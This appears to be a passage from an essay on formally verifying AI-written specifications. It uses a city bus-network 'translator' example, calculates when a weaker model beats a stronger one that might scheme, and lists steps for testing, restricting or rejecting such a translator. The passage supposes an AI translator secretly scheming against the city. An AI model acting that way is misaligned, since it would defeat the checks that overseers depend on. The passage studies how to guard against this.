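Some formal verification engineers see complex specifications as the greatest risk to assurance. A complicated specification needs a complicated program, and the proof has to deal with both. Requirements also affect one another, and the number of pairs that might interact rises from 45 with ten requirements to 435 with 30. From this point of view, people are like very old, undocumented software, and a specification that tries to describe their values will probably contain mistakes.

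These engineers sometimes reduce the risk by verifying a larger system. A proof about a C program usually relies on a formal description of C, which may be wrong. If the engineers also verify the compiler and the hardware, they can state the final theorem in terms of what the machine does. The description of C then becomes a step inside the proof, so a mistake in it will either make the proof fail or have no effect on whether the theorem is true.

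One argument from 2026 applies this to models of humans. A future AI system might build detailed models of people to do its job, even if its top-level specification doesn't mention people. If someone could prove that the system meets this specification, its models of people would not have to be in the trusted computing base.

For the bus project, the council could adopt a short list of measurable goals, such as a stop within 400 metres of every home and a trip of at most 40 minutes from each stop to the hospital. The translator could use everything it knows about the mayor to propose routes or tighter rules. If it misunderstood the mayor, the mistake would matter less because the checker would still enforce the council's goals. The translator would remain in the trusted base for any request that goes beyond the list.

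The bus example also shows where the argument is weakest. Someone has to choose 400 metres, and to choose well they need to know how far an elderly person can walk. The short list still depends on human judgement, though it improves matters by letting the council examine that judgement. The larger proposal is speculative. Engineers can verify a compiler because people designed the language it implements, but humans have no designed specification, and no existing method could prove that a model of them is good enough.

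### A break-even over 1,000 requests

Whether a weak translator is worth its extra mistakes depends on how likely a stronger one is to scheme. Suppose the city will make 1,000 requests. A weak translator gets 5% of them wrong, or 50, and a strong one gets 1% wrong, or 10. If checks catch 80% of the errors, 10 get through with the weak translator and 2 with the strong one.

Let each uncaught error cost 1 unit and let a scheming translator cost 10,000. The weak translator's 8 extra errors cost 8 units. The strong one's expected cost from scheming is 10,000 times the probability $p$ that it schemes at some point during the 1,000 requests. The weak translator is therefore better once $p$ exceeds

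$$p^* = \frac{1{,}000 \times (0.05 - 0.01) \times (1 - 0.80) \times 1}{10{,}000} = 0.08\%$$

If checks catch 95% of errors, 2.5 and 0.5 errors get through, and the threshold falls to 0.02%. Better checks strengthen the case for the weak translator because they reduce the harm from its errors.

The calculation assumes that the weak translator never schemes, that the checks catch the same share of both translators' errors and do nothing about scheming, that every uncaught error costs the same, and that catching and correcting errors is free. All of these are doubtful:

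- If the weak translator might also scheme, the threshold applies to the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose tests leave a 1% chance that it is capable of scheming and one capable model in ten would do it. Its own risk is then 0.1%, and the strong translator's would have to exceed 0.18%.
- In Liu and colleagues' results, checks reduced the small model's wrong answers from 24 to 9 but Opus's only from 9 to 7. At those rates, 1,000 requests would leave about 94 and 73 errors, and the threshold would be 0.21%.
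- Some mistakes are much worse than others. If one uncaught error in ten costs 100 units because the city builds the network before anyone notices, the average error costs 10.9 units and the threshold rises to 0.87%.
- The cost of scheming is a guess. If safeguards around the strong translator limited the damage to 1,000 units, the original threshold would be 0.8%.

No known test can measure a probability of scheming as small as 0.08%, so the city can't check whether its risk is above or below that threshold. But someone who thinks a leading model has even a 1% chance of scheming would choose the weak translator under any of these variations, while someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 would choose the strong one. The city's money is better spent on preventing the few very expensive mistakes than on reducing the ordinary error rate from 5% to 4%.

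### Accepting, restricting or rejecting a translator

The city could consider these in the following order, so that the reasons to stop that are easiest to find come first. The numbers are examples and should depend on what is at stake.

1. Write down what the translator may affect and what the worst plausible mistake would cost. If a mistake could cause serious harm that nobody could undo, have people write that part of the specification and use the translator only to suggest omissions.
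2. Inspect the software around the translator. Engineers should verify the checker, the definitions of the approved terms and the channel to the solver, and confirm that the city can tell which version of the translator is running. Stop here if the translator can bypass any of this.
3. Test the translation itself. Ask experts to write specifications for 300 requests without seeing the translator's versions. Include unusual, mistaken and reworded requests. Then run both versions on thousands of sample networks and examine every case in which they disagree. Count errors of meaning that survive the aids. If none survive in 300 requests, the city can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% for requests of this kind.
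4. Test whether the translator is too weak to scheme, with its real tools and documents and after fine-tuning on correct answers. Test it together with the solver if they can exchange anything beyond specifications and lists of routes. An internal audit can add evidence but shouldn't replace this step.
5. Estimate the break-even with the error rates from step 3, and compare the translator with the best alternative, including planners who work without one.
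6. Decide:
   - Accept the translator if few errors survive, it fails the strategy tests by a clear margin and the comparison favours it.
   - Restrict it to fixed forms if it is reliable only for certain requests. If the strategy tests are inconclusive, treat it as untrusted and have a person approve every specification with the help of worked cases.
   - Reject it if serious errors survive even with fixed forms, or if the people who would have to check its work can't keep up.
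7. Repeat steps 3 and 4 before using new weights, a new system prompt, new tools or documents, or a new solver. Repeat step 3 when the city starts making a new kind of request or discovers a wrong specification after approval, and step 4 when researchers publish a better way to draw out a model's abilities. Even if nothing seems to have changed, retest once a year, and test any replacement from the beginning.
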